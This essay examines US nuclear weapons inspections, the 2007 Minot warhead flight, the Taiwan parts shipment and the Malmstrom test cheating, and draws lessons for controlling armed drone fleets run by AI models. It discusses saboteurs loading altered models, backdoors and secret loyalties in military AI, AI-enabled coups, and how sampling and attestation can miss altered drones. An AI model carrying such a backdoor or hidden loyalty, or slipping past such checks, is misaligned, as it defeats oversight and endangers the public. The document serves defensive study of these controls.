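Each military service inspects its own nuclear units. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, trains the inspectors and oversees their work. If a unit fails, the Department of Defense requires the service to notify a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours of the closing briefing and to describe the deficiencies in detail.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008), more than 140 inspectors from five organizations spent nearly ten days inspecting the 5th Bomb Wing at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, in May 2008. Two more organizations provided oversight. The inspectors examined technical operations, management, security, the movement of weapons, storage and maintenance facilities, supply and safety.

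The inspectors commended 86 people and 30 teams but found deficiencies in security and in the movement of weapons, and they rated the wing unsatisfactory overall. One inspector said that even the wrong tire pressure on a transport vehicle could cause a whole unit to fail. The wing stayed certified, and inspectors were to return within 90 days to recheck the necessary areas.

These inspections were supposed to take place every 18 months, but Minot's previous one had been 23 months earlier, in June 2006. In between, the wing had mistakenly flown six nuclear-armed missiles to Louisiana. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Meltdown* reports that the wing lost its certification for about seven months as a result, which may explain the delay.

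The U.S. Navy's rules were stricter in some ways. *Department of the Navy Nuclear Weapons Technical Inspections* (2010), since revised, required an inspection every 15 months, give or take three. A unit that exceeded this interval without permission lost its certification. Some inspections came with at most three working days' warning. A single critical deficiency could decertify a unit, and a decertified unit could not handle real weapons. If a unit failed and then passed an on-the-spot reinspection, the Navy still recorded a failure in its statistics. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also assessed the Navy's inspectors while they worked.

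The current Air Force rules seem intended to make inspections less burdensome. The Department of the Air Force (2023) tells commanders to focus on the mission rather than the inspection, and lets inspectors choose what to examine according to risk. Inspectors can do part of a unit's initial inspection remotely. In a memorandum valid for at most a year, the Department of the Air Force (2024) left the ratings to an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had inspectors examine how units issue sealed authenticators and similar material.

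Outsiders can no longer see how units perform under these rules. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the military had begun to classify inspection grades, including whether a unit passed or failed.

### What a failure means

Air Force units passed all 18 of their surety inspections in 2006 and 2007. In 2008, they failed five of 22, as The Washington Times (2009) reported from Air Force and task force data. The failures involved three missile wings and two bomber wings. If the five failures had been spread at random among the 40 inspections, the chance of all five falling in 2008 would have been about 4 percent, so either the units had probably become worse or the inspections had become harder.

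The inspections had become harder by the end of the year. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff who led an inquiry into the Minot flight, told the Senate in February 2008 that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A later task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, concluded from ten years of pass rates that something was "clearly wrong" with the inspections. The 5th Bomb Wing must have passed in June 2006, since every unit did, and its mistaken flight from Minot took place 14 months later.

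The Air Force argued that failures showed how demanding the inspections were. It repeated this argument in August 2013, when the 341st Missile Wing at Malmstrom failed because of one exercise out of several. In *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection*, Air Force Global Strike Command attributed the result to "tactical-level errors" unrelated to command and control of the weapons. Its commander, Lieutenant General James Kowalski, said that the inspections were "designed to be tough to pass" and that a failure didn't mean the wing couldn't do its job.

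The Associated Press later obtained the inspection report through a freedom of information request. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the exercise simulated the capture of a nuclear weapon, and that the wing's guards could not quickly get it back. The Air Force said the wing had since made all the corrections the review proposed.

Kowalski had a reasonable point about the arithmetic. Suppose an inspection has 20 exercises and a unit must pass them all. A unit with a 99 percent chance of passing each one would still fail the inspection about 18 percent of the time, and a unit with a 95 percent chance would fail 64 percent of the time. Some failures are therefore normal even among good units, and a long run of perfect results should make people suspicious.

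He also told the Associated Press that inspectors had found more and more problems at the missile wings after 2009, and then fewer after 2011. He took this as a sign that better inspections were improving the units. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the units had simply learned what the inspectors looked for.

A wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming failed its inspection in December 2008 because it had not properly documented tests on its missiles. A demanding inspector might well be the main reason for such a result. That explanation is weakest for the exercise that Malmstrom failed, because recapturing a stolen weapon is one of the most important things a guard force does. Since a paperwork fault and a failed recapture can both lead to an "unsatisfactory", the grade alone is a very poor guide to the danger.

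### When inspections get in the way

The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), by a panel of outside experts that Welch also led, found that the extra scrutiny after the Minot flight had worked and that the operating units had largely recovered their discipline. It also found that the inspections had continued at full intensity and by 2010 had become counterproductive.

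The board counted the days at Minot, which has both a bomber wing and a missile wing:

| Year | Days with a major inspection or similar event | Days free of special events, including weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 190 | 69 |
| 2009 | 204 | 65 |
| 2010, to August | 168 | 25 |

The same people prepared for each inspection and took part in it, so they often had no time to correct the faults it found before the next team arrived. Visits meant to help units prepare had become inspections too. Nearly half of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy or inspected the rest.

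In Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors might examine a unit of fewer than 150 people, and eight or ten might watch two technicians do one job. Technicians could spend over an hour recording the scratches on a worn training weapon before starting a task that normally took 30 minutes. At least one unit failed because the inspectors had been distracted and would not accept that a technician had performed a step they hadn't seen.

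The board recommended returning to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months, with repeat visits only after an unsatisfactory rating or a significant negative trend. Units would correct lesser faults on their own authority. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, agreed that the system had "gone amok" but noted that the report didn't detail how much the extra inspections had improved the units' proficiency. Without that evidence, it's hard to determine how many inspections are enough.

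The Air Force had already shown that a small inspection team can do useful work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that about 12 inspectors retested F.E. Warren's wing in March 2009 on the areas it had failed, and that the wing passed.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

In April 2013 the same Defense Science Board task force published a follow-up review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*, the review found the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional" and the inspections improved. Nine months later, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on their proficiency tests.

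Agents investigating drug activity discovered the cheating by accident when they found test material on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The official investigation concluded that the cheating might never have come to light without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

The case eventually implicated 100 officers, though investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The remaining 91 were nearly half of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the investigation's breakdown for 79 of them:

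| What the officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Only sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for information but didn't get it | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and didn't report it | 5 |

Four officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the center of the exchanges, according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014).

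The investigators blamed the way commanders used the tests. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes their finding that leaders sent "conflicting messages" about integrity and test performance. Commanders pressed young officers for high scores while tacitly condoning bending the rules. The investigators found no commander who took part in the cheating or knew of its specific forms, but the Air Force removed nine commanders for inadequate oversight, and the wing commander resigned.

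When nearly every officer must score close to 100 percent, the scores no longer distinguish competent officers from those who got help from a friend, and officers have a strong reason to hide what they don't know. A drone force would have the same trouble if it judged mechanics by written tests, or units by how few faults they reported.

### Taking weapons apart

Inspecting people and paperwork would not have found the corroded mechanism inside the W47 warhead. The Department of Energy looks for such faults through stockpile surveillance. It regularly picks weapons of each type at random and returns them to a plant, where technicians take them apart and test the components. Some of the weapons go on test flights after technicians have replaced the nuclear material with instruments and inert parts.

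The choice has to be random because a unit that picked its own weapons might send the ones in the best condition. The sample also has to be large enough. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated trials of an AI model. If a fraction *p* of a large stock has a fault that the examination always reveals, *n* randomly chosen weapons are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find at least one faulty weapon with confidence *c*, the examiners need this probability to be no more than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

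*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have 90 percent confidence of finding a fault present in 10 percent of the stock, the examiners need to sample 22 weapons, because ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) is 21.9. At the same confidence, they need 230 weapons if the fault is in 1 percent of the stock and four if it is in half.

Small samples work well for detecting aging and manufacturing faults because these faults tend to affect many weapons of the same type. Examiners need to find only one faulty weapon to prompt a wider search.

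### Five altered drones among 2,000

A saboteur has no reason to alter as much as 10 percent of a fleet. Suppose five drones out of 2,000 run an altered model, and inspectors check 230 at random. Each altered drone has an 88.5 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.885<sup>5</sup>, or 54 percent, so the inspectors would find at least one only about 46 percent of the time.

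To reach 90 percent, they would have to check about 740 drones. (The formula above gives 920 because it assumes a stock so large that removing the sample makes no difference.) If the saboteur had altered only one drone, they would have to check 1,800.

The sample would also have to be larger if the check were imperfect. If it recognized an altered drone only 80 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least one with a sample of 230 would drop to 38 percent. Repeating the sample helps if the altered drones stay in the fleet. Four monthly samples of 230 would have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one, but by then the altered drones might have flown for months.

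Inspectors are more likely to find an alteration if they know how it would spread. Suppose 100 maintenance laptops each load the model onto 20 drones, and a saboteur has rigged one laptop to alter all 20 of its drones. A random sample of 100 drones would include at least one altered drone about 64 percent of the time. If the inspectors instead chose one drone from each laptop's group, their 100 checks would always include an altered drone.

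### Which checks can use a sample

A force should check every drone when a single altered one is dangerous and the check is easy. It can check a sample when the likely faults are widespread, or when the check is slow or destroys the drone.

| Check | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, settings and other listed files | Every drone, at every start | The check is automatic, and a saboteur may alter only one drone |
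| Possession of the right key | Every drone | A stolen or substituted drone may be the only one of its kind |
| Seals on ports and on the gate | Every drone | A two-person team can check one in a minute or so |
| Behavior of the approved model | A few machines of each hardware type, with very many test images | Every copy has the same weights and so the same hidden faults |
| Replay of recorded missions | A sample that includes drones from every laptop | The replay takes time and computing power |
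| Disassembly to examine chips and wiring | A small random sample | The work is slow and may damage the drone |
| Wear in cameras, batteries and firing circuits | A random sample | Aging usually affects many drones |

Testing more drones does little to reveal a fault in the model they share. If 2,000 drones run the same files on the same hardware, showing one image to each is roughly equivalent to showing 2,000 images to one drone. Finding a fault depends mainly on how many different situations the testers try, so the three million trials in the earlier example could all use one copy of the model.

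Altered chips are the hardest case. If a saboteur replaced the security chips in five drones with ones that send false reports, the automatic checks might pass all five. Taking apart 20 of the 2,000 drones would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of them. Sampling can't make up for poor custody of the chips, so two-person control has to keep the saboteur away from them.

### An unannounced inspection for a drone unit

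Three working days' notice does little harm in a nuclear inspection, because a unit can't rebuild a faulty warhead in that time. But a drone unit could reload the approved model on all its machines overnight, so its inspections should be unannounced.

Consider a unit with 200 drones and ten loading laptops. A team of 12 inspectors from outside the unit's chain of command could examine it in two days:

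1. An hour before the team arrives, headquarters collects an attestation report from every drone it can reach. If someone reloads a drone when the inspectors appear at the gate, its next report may differ from this one.
2. The unit stops loading software and connecting laptops. Drones on a mission continue it, and the inspectors check them when they return.
3. Four pairs of inspectors connect their own device to each drone. They check its files, settings in use and key, and compare its seals with the logbook. At five minutes a drone, this takes about four hours.
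4. Headquarters draws serial numbers at random, with one drone from each laptop's group. The team replays the recorded images from these ten drones on a reference machine and takes two of the ten apart.
5. The inspectors plant faults on unarmed drones. They might lower a confidence threshold, replace a seal with one whose number isn't in the logbook, or send an expired update order. They record whether the unit notices and what it does next.
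6. The unit launches 20 unarmed drones on a valid order while the inspectors simulate jamming. The team counts how many wrongly refuse to start or lose permission to fire.

The fifth step resembles Malmstrom's recapture exercise, because it tests how people respond when a control has failed. The sixth tests the "always" requirement.

The whole visit would take 24 inspector-days, compared with about 1,400 for Minot in 2008. The comparison is loose because a drone unit has far less to guard than a nuclear bomber wing, but automatic checks would save much of the labor. A second agency could occasionally send one or two people to assess the inspectors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Defense Science Board also advised inspectors to assess a unit but not teach it, and the same rule would suit this team.

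Some faults should be enough on their own to fail a unit, such as an armed drone with an unapproved configuration or a mechanic who can load a model alone. Inspectors should record a missing logbook signature in the report, but it should not decide the grade. The report should give the reason for any failure alongside the grade, so that commanders know whether a unit failed over a bad tire or a lost weapon. As in the Navy, the first result should stay on record even if the unit quickly corrects the fault.

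The force should also treat a fault more leniently if the unit found and reported it before the inspection. Otherwise units would have the same incentive to hide problems that the officers at Malmstrom had. The Navy's chief inspectors had to pay particular attention to how well a unit assessed itself.

If headquarters inspected each unit exactly every 18 months, a saboteur could restore the approved files just before each visit. Headquarters could instead give each unit a 1 in 18 chance of inspection each month, which would keep the average interval at 18 months. But about 13 percent of units would go three years without an inspection, so headquarters should also inspect any unit that has not had one for 24 months.

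## The 2006 Taiwan shipment and the 2007 Minot flight

Between inspections, a military force depends on daily records and handovers to know where each item is and what is inside it. In the US military, these failed twice in 13 months. In August 2006, a depot in Utah sent four missile nose-cone assemblies to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. In August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads to Louisiana by mistake. Official investigators attributed both failures to ordinary errors, not theft or sabotage.

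### Six warheads to Louisiana

The Air Force was retiring its advanced cruise missiles. Technicians at Minot removed the warheads, and bombers ferried the inert missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base. Each bomber could carry 12 missiles, with six on a pylon, or rack, under each wing.

The trouble began with a change of pylons. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by Larry Welch's task force, found that Minot's munitions squadron had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The squadron changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day. The replaced pylon still had its warheads, and the crews' documents still listed it for collection.

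Five checks should then have caught the mistake before takeoff. The times below come from a U.S. Air Force timeline, and most of the details come from the board's report and the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007).

| Time | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, from 8:20 a.m. | The crew that opens the store verifies the payload of every missile inside | It did not examine all the pylons |
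| Before 9:25 a.m. | The towing crew verifies the payloads before it hitches up the trailer | It hitched up during the first inspection and verified nothing |
| 9:25 a.m. | The munitions control center looks up the pylons in its database | It approved the move without looking, though the database would have shown that one pylon was not ready |
| From 9:44 a.m. | The aircraft's crew chief verifies the payloads before accepting them | He did not, and nobody noticed the warheads during seven hours of loading |
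| August 30, from 6:45 a.m. | The aircrew checks every missile | The radar navigator spot-checked the right pylon only, which was the inert one |
| 8:37 p.m. | The receiving crew at Barksdale verifies the payloads | It followed the procedure and found the warheads |

The warheads went unnoticed for a little over 36 hours. They spent the night on the bomber at Minot, flew for less than three hours, and sat at Barksdale for another nine. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), chairman Carl Levin said that nobody had noticed they were missing. He pointed out that a crew forced to jettison its missiles would not have known that it was dropping plutonium. Major General Richard Newton told reporters that the weapons had been secure at all times. When one asked whether the parked bomber had been guarded as closely as one known to carry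 nuclear weapons, he would say only that the flight line was secure.

### Why five checks failed together

Live and inert missiles looked the same from outside, and the rules let a base keep both in one building if it marked the inert ones visibly. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007, Minot used a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Defense Science Board found no written rule that specified what the marking should be.

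The first inspection should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work in the building until it was done. To save time, crews routinely hitched up trailers before it was finished. Some crews told the board they did not take "verify" on their checklist to mean a physical check. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover. It kept that rule for land-based missile warheads because those regularly leave the base.

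Newton called the flight an isolated incident involving a few airmen and said the procedures were sound. The board found the same confusion among other crews, which is hard to reconcile with his account. He was right that storing live and inert missiles together broke no rule, but this suggests the rules were part of the problem.

Each crew seems to have assumed that the missiles were inert, and this shared belief made five checks worth little more than one. Suppose each check misses one wrong payload in ten. If the misses are independent, all five checks will miss only one in 100,000. But if everyone skips the checks on one flight in 100 because they believe the cargo is harmless, at least one wrong payload in 100 will get through, and adding a sixth check of the same kind would hardly change that.

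### Nose cones in place of batteries

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken ICBM Parts Shipment Under Scrutiny* describes the Minuteman III parts sent to Taiwan as nonnuclear but classified fuse assemblies for the missile's nose cone. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, led the inquiry. The public version of his report, *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008), leaves out much of the timeline, but the main errors are clear.

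The four assemblies were shipped to the depot in March 2005, and staff there evidently recorded them as batteries. Military warehouses identify each type of item by a stock number, and workers fill orders by that number without opening the containers. When Taiwan's order for four helicopter batteries arrived, the depot sent four containers of missile parts instead.

Donald's team found the same kinds of error still happening in 2008:

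- Receiving staff did not open containers that arrived without the required stock number.
- Bases and the depot reused containers without removing the old labels.
- Some containers of nose-cone assemblies had the stock number of an empty barrel, or a packaging code that looked like a stock number.
- The depot had separate addresses for classified and unclassified deliveries, but managers had never entered the classified address for these parts.

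The team also learned of a fifth assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery. It had arrived by a similar route about a year after the other four, so this kind of mistake had happened more than once.

The depot's contractor advertised a rate of one classified shipping error in 180,000 transactions. It counted the errors that customers reported, but auditors had found that Air Force bases failed to send 61 percent of the required reports. If other customers were no better, the true rate was at least one in 70,000, not counting errors that nobody noticed.

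The assemblies reached Taiwan in October and November 2006. The US Army command handling the sale reported a discrepancy in January 2007 but did not follow up until June. At some point the Defense Logistics Agency, which ran the depot, authorized disposal of the items without finding out what they were. American officials secured them on March 21, 2008, about 17 months after they arrived. According to the US Air Force's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, the officials did so within a few hours of Taiwanese officials telling them about the wrong items.

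Until the late 1990s, the Air Force ran a separate system for such parts. A directorate in San Antonio tracked them by serial number and kept classified ones in their own part of the warehouse. After a 1995 decision to close the center there, the Air Force moved the parts into the general supply system. Donald judged that the general system could have kept control of them if everyone had followed its procedures flawlessly, but there was no independent check to catch errors. By 2008 the Air Force could not say exactly how many of these assemblies it had.

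### A record nobody read and a record that was wrong

Checking the database would have caught the error at Minot, where the record was correct, but not at the Utah depot, where the record was wrong. Only opening one of the four containers the depot sent would have exposed that error. A force therefore has to check both the record and the object.

Both inquiries also blamed senior leaders for losing interest in nuclear work after the Cold War. B-52 and weapons-handling crews told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. In many headquarters, the most senior person who worked on it daily was a colonel, whereas in 1990 it had been a general. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, agreed. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), concluded that no single command had overall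 responsibility for the nuclear mission.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a general with more time for nuclear matters would not necessarily have noticed a sheet of paper on a pylon. The board thought the missile force, unlike the bombers, had remained tightly focused on its mission. But a month after the board's report was published, missile parts were discovered in Taiwan, and Donald found declining standards in the missile force too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized Schlesinger's report for moving from fixing the problems to promoting nuclear weapons.

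### What the locks and codes did

The public reports contain little about the warheads' coded locks, so their role has to be inferred from their purpose. If the locks were working, nobody on the bomber could have armed the warheads without the code. That would have been valuable protection if a thief or a rogue crew member had discovered the warheads first.

But a lock works only when someone tries to arm the weapon, and nobody did. It raised no alarm when the warheads left storage at Minot, and it could not have kept plutonium from scattering in a crash. The assemblies sent to Taiwan were only parts, so no code protected them, and anyone who opened the containers could see their classified design.

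Locks may even make people more relaxed about custody, though neither inquiry suggests that this happened. In the terms used for a single machine, both incidents were failures of identity, and the codes were protecting authority.

### Resignations and a new command

The Air Force counted its whole nuclear stockpile and found nothing else out of place. It removed seven leaders, including Minot's wing commander, and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The 5th Bomb Wing lost its nuclear certification until March 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

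After the Taiwan shipment came to light, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. Miles, in *Air Force 'moving in right direction' on nuclear program, Gates says*, links the resignations to both the shipment and the Minot flight. The two men left on June 5, 2008, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents.

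The inquiries disagreed about reorganization. Welch's board considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one numbered air force, a level below a major command, but feared that reorganizing would delay more urgent fixes. Schlesinger's task force wanted a single major command and thought anything less would leave some of the main causes in place. In October 2008 the Air Force announced Air Force Global Strike Command, which took over the nuclear bombers and missiles.

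The board also recommended that crews again check serial numbers and sign a form at every change of custody, and that bases stop storing nuclear weapons alongside other missiles. The Air Force took back distribution of nuclear-related parts from the Defense Logistics Agency and set up a system meant to show the location and condition of each part.

Units did not all adopt the new rules at once. A January 2008 revision required missile crews to fax signed custody forms to the officer who accounts for the weapons. When Donald's team visited Malmstrom that spring, most of the fax machines in the field were broken, so crews were emailing forms with the names typed in. Two groups at the Utah base that manage and repair missile parts had not received the report on the Minot flight.

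### Test models on armed drones

A drone force will have its own live and inert versions. Suppose a base has two versions of model 8. The operational version targets armored vehicles, while the test version targets any truck with an orange panel, so that staff can test it on old trucks at a firing range. Both files are 20 gigabytes, and their names differ by one word. Both have valid signatures, because the approving office also signed the test version for use on the range.

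If a mechanic loads the test version onto an armed drone, the drone may request a strike on a road-repair truck. If he loads the operational version onto a drone at the range, it will ignore the orange panels and may pick out a real armored vehicle nearby. The second mistake is closer to Minot, because everyone at the range expects a harmless exercise. A hash check would catch either mistake only if it compared the loaded version with the correct order. A mechanic working from an outdated list, as the Minot crews were, would find that the hashes matched and miss the mistake.

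The two versions should therefore be on separate servers, with separate loading laptops and separate signing keys. An armed drone that holds only the operational public key will reject every test file, even if a mechanic tries to load one by mistake. If a test model is approved for operations, the office can sign the same weights with the operational key, and a matching hash will confirm that the weights are unchanged. When a drone moves between the range and operations, technicians should change its keys in a workshop with the firing circuit disconnected, and erase the old model before loading the new one.

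Machines should read the labels, because people stop noticing them. The signed file list could include an entry such as "test, range 4 only, expires June 30", and the loader on an armed drone would refuse anything marked "test". The crew's display should take the version from this entry rather than the folder name, since someone may have reused the folder, just as the depot reused its containers. Each airframe also needs an electronic tag that the laptop reads before loading anything, so that the right model doesn't go into the wrong drone.

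A fresh check should follow every handover, whether from server to laptop, laptop to drone, or mechanic to launch crew. The receiver's equipment should hash the files it received and compare the result with the current order from headquarters, even if the files are marked as already verified. The next step should stay blocked until the check is finished. The check would take 40 seconds for a 20-gigabyte model, so crews would have much less reason to skip it than to skip a 45-minute inspection. When headquarters changes the plan, the new order should cancel every work list based on the old one.

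These checks could still all fail at once if headquarters' own database listed the test version as operational and the office had signed it with the wrong key. The drone force therefore needs a way to check the installed version directly, the equivalent of opening the container. Before launch, the crew could show the drone's camera a picture of a truck with an orange panel. Only the test version would report a target.

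Headquarters also has to notice what is missing or out of place. It could compare each drone's attestation report with the schedule every hour, and raise an alarm if an operational model appears on a drone assigned to the range. The report about the parts in Taiwan stayed open for 14 months, so if a unit reports a file it doesn't recognize, someone should have to identify it within a day, and nobody should be able to delete it before then.

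## Who may approve, unlock and change a configuration

Hashes, signatures and attestation all check whether a drone matches what headquarters has approved. An official who controls the approval can approve a model of his choosing, and it will pass all these checks. Nuclear forces face a similar danger from anyone who controls their codes or certificates, and they reduce it by dividing the work among several agencies.

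### Which divisions check abuse

The Energy Department designs American warheads and their locks, while the Defense Department holds and operates most of the finished weapons. The NSA makes the codes, the services' safety offices certify equipment, and the president authorizes use. According to Cortino and Murphy, Strategic Command prepares the options before the president decides and sends the orders to silos, bombers and submarines afterwards.

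Dividing a job checks abuse only if the second body can stop the first and doesn't take orders from it. Some of the nuclear divisions pass this test better than others:

| Division | Does it check abuse? |
|---|---|
| The NSA makes the codes, and crews operate the weapons | Yes, if crews can't get a code without an order |
| A program office develops software, and a safety office certifies it | Yes, but both belong to the same service, and senior officials can accept extra risk |
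| The Energy Department designs the locks, and the military holds the weapons | Partly: a unit can't easily bypass a lock it didn't design, but the designers can't intervene once the unit has the code |
| Strategic Command prepares options, and the president chooses | Hardly: this mostly divides labor |
| A duty officer checks the president's identity | It stops an impostor, but not the president |

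The Department of Energy controls the designs, but its power over the military is limited because its protective features must be consistent with the military's operational requirements. It scrutinizes its own designers and suppliers more closely. Its Nuclear Enterprise Assurance program is meant to detect sabotage at any point in a weapon's life, including design and production, and the department's field offices must base their audits on independent reviews.

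All these bodies belong to the executive branch, and the president can replace the people who run them.

### Why the codes don't restrain the president

To order a strike, the president proves his identity with the codes on his card, and nobody else has to agree. Blair and colleagues explain that the Pentagon's command center then sends the order directly to the crews. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but land-based missile crews need only two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire their weapons, which leaves little time to object.

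In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out any unusual order from the president. He had no clear legal authority to do so, and nobody knows whether the instruction would have worked.

The codes restrain subordinates, allies and thieves. Civilian leaders wanted this because they saw the codes as a way to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. A drone force that copied the nuclear system would therefore have good protection against a rogue colonel but almost no protection against a rogue head of government.

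### Authority given in advance

During the Cold War, presidents also gave the military some of their authority over nuclear weapons in advance. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult the president or if nobody could reach him. John F. Kennedy kept the arrangement and Lyndon Johnson revised it. The government did not release the documents for decades.

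A surprise attack on Washington might kill everyone entitled to send a code. Delegation dealt with this problem, which no lock can solve, but it left the decision to unelected officers acting on instructions written for an imagined crisis. Until Johnson changed them in 1968, the instructions called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if that attack was accidental or conventional.

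A president might still delegate authority this way after a first, limited strike. For such a strike, crews receive a selective code that lets them fire only specific missiles at specific targets. But Blair and colleagues warn that a president who expects to lose contact has good reasons to release a universal code, which unlocks everything. The military could then launch further strikes the president had never approved until someone changed the codes, which could take weeks for some submarines.

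Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) places such choices on a scale between two kinds of civilian control. Under "assertive" control, civilians keep the means of using the weapons out of military hands. Under "delegative" control, they give officers the weapons and the freedom to act, and rely on the officers' professionalism. The United States began near the assertive end, with a civilian agency holding the bombs. Control loosened in the 1950s as the military took custody and Eisenhower delegated authority, and PALs later tightened it again.

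Tighter control makes unauthorized use of a weapon less likely but raises the risk that the weapon won't be usable when its use is authorized. In an article on new nuclear states, Feaver argued that governments loosen control when they fear losing their weapons in a sudden attack, and tighten it when they distrust their officers. Both pressures will affect automated forces, which may have to react in seconds. But Feaver's scale runs from loose to tight civilian control of the military, and a force under very tight civilian control could still obey a civilian who wanted to seize power.

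### Changing a force without giving an order

A general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to order them to, and they may refuse or tell a reporter. An official who wants drones to do it could approve a new model or edit the list of permitted targets. That could change the behavior of 2,000 drones overnight, without anyone receiving an order they could refuse. The new model might also contain a backdoor that only one person knew how to trigger.

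Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, above all soldiers, and the paper argues that AI could remove this need. A head of state could openly deploy military AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, and that loyalty might survive in every system built from the model.

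Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup.

This argument supports requiring several people to approve an update, because a limit on who may give orders is of little use if one person can install a model that ignores it. The requirement also partly restores the old need for cooperation, since a plotter would have to persuade or deceive people in different offices, any of whom might expose the plot.

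Training models to refuse orders that are part of a coup is harder to reconcile with democratic control, because somebody has to decide which orders those are. A model that mistakes a legitimate order for part of a coup during a real emergency will deny authorized use.

### Speed, secrecy and elected leaders

Each added approver can delay an update and gives an enemy another target to kill, jam or hack. But testing new weights will usually take far longer than signing them, so a second or third signature may add little delay if the approvers examine the model at the same time.

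Each approver may also learn the model's weaknesses, which an enemy would want to know. The approvers don't all need the same information. A civilian official has to know that an update adds a class of target, but not which decoys fool the old model. However, an official who sees only a summary has to rely on the person who wrote it.

The objection about accountability is the hardest to answer. Voters can remove a president but not a safety engineer, so it may seem undemocratic to let the engineer block a weapon that the president wants. One reply is that legislators, who are also elected, can create the safety office by law. The office could also be limited to refusing changes, which would leave the last approved configuration in place.

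Senior Pentagon officials can accept nuclear risks above the normal limit, which suggests a compromise. A similar rule would make sense when the safety office thinks a new drone model is not reliable enough. It would be a bad one for changes that affect whom the drones may attack inside their own country, because the official who wants the change may be the danger.

### What a supplier can change

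The company that trains a model has some power over the military that uses it, even if the company never signs an update. Much of the evidence on this power is in court records from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the Pentagon designate the company a supply chain risk.

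Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behavior in the middle of a war. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael cited a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

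Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. He said his company had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. He defended the limit on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for it.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The usage limits exist only in the contract. To change a model's behavior, the company must train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it.

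The government didn't rebut this evidence, and its argument changed. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The department's lawyers then argued that their true concern was a "poisoned" new version rather than real-time access.

Courts applying different laws have reached different results. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court interpreted one procurement law as aimed at covert sabotage and found no basis for expecting sabotage from Anthropic. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

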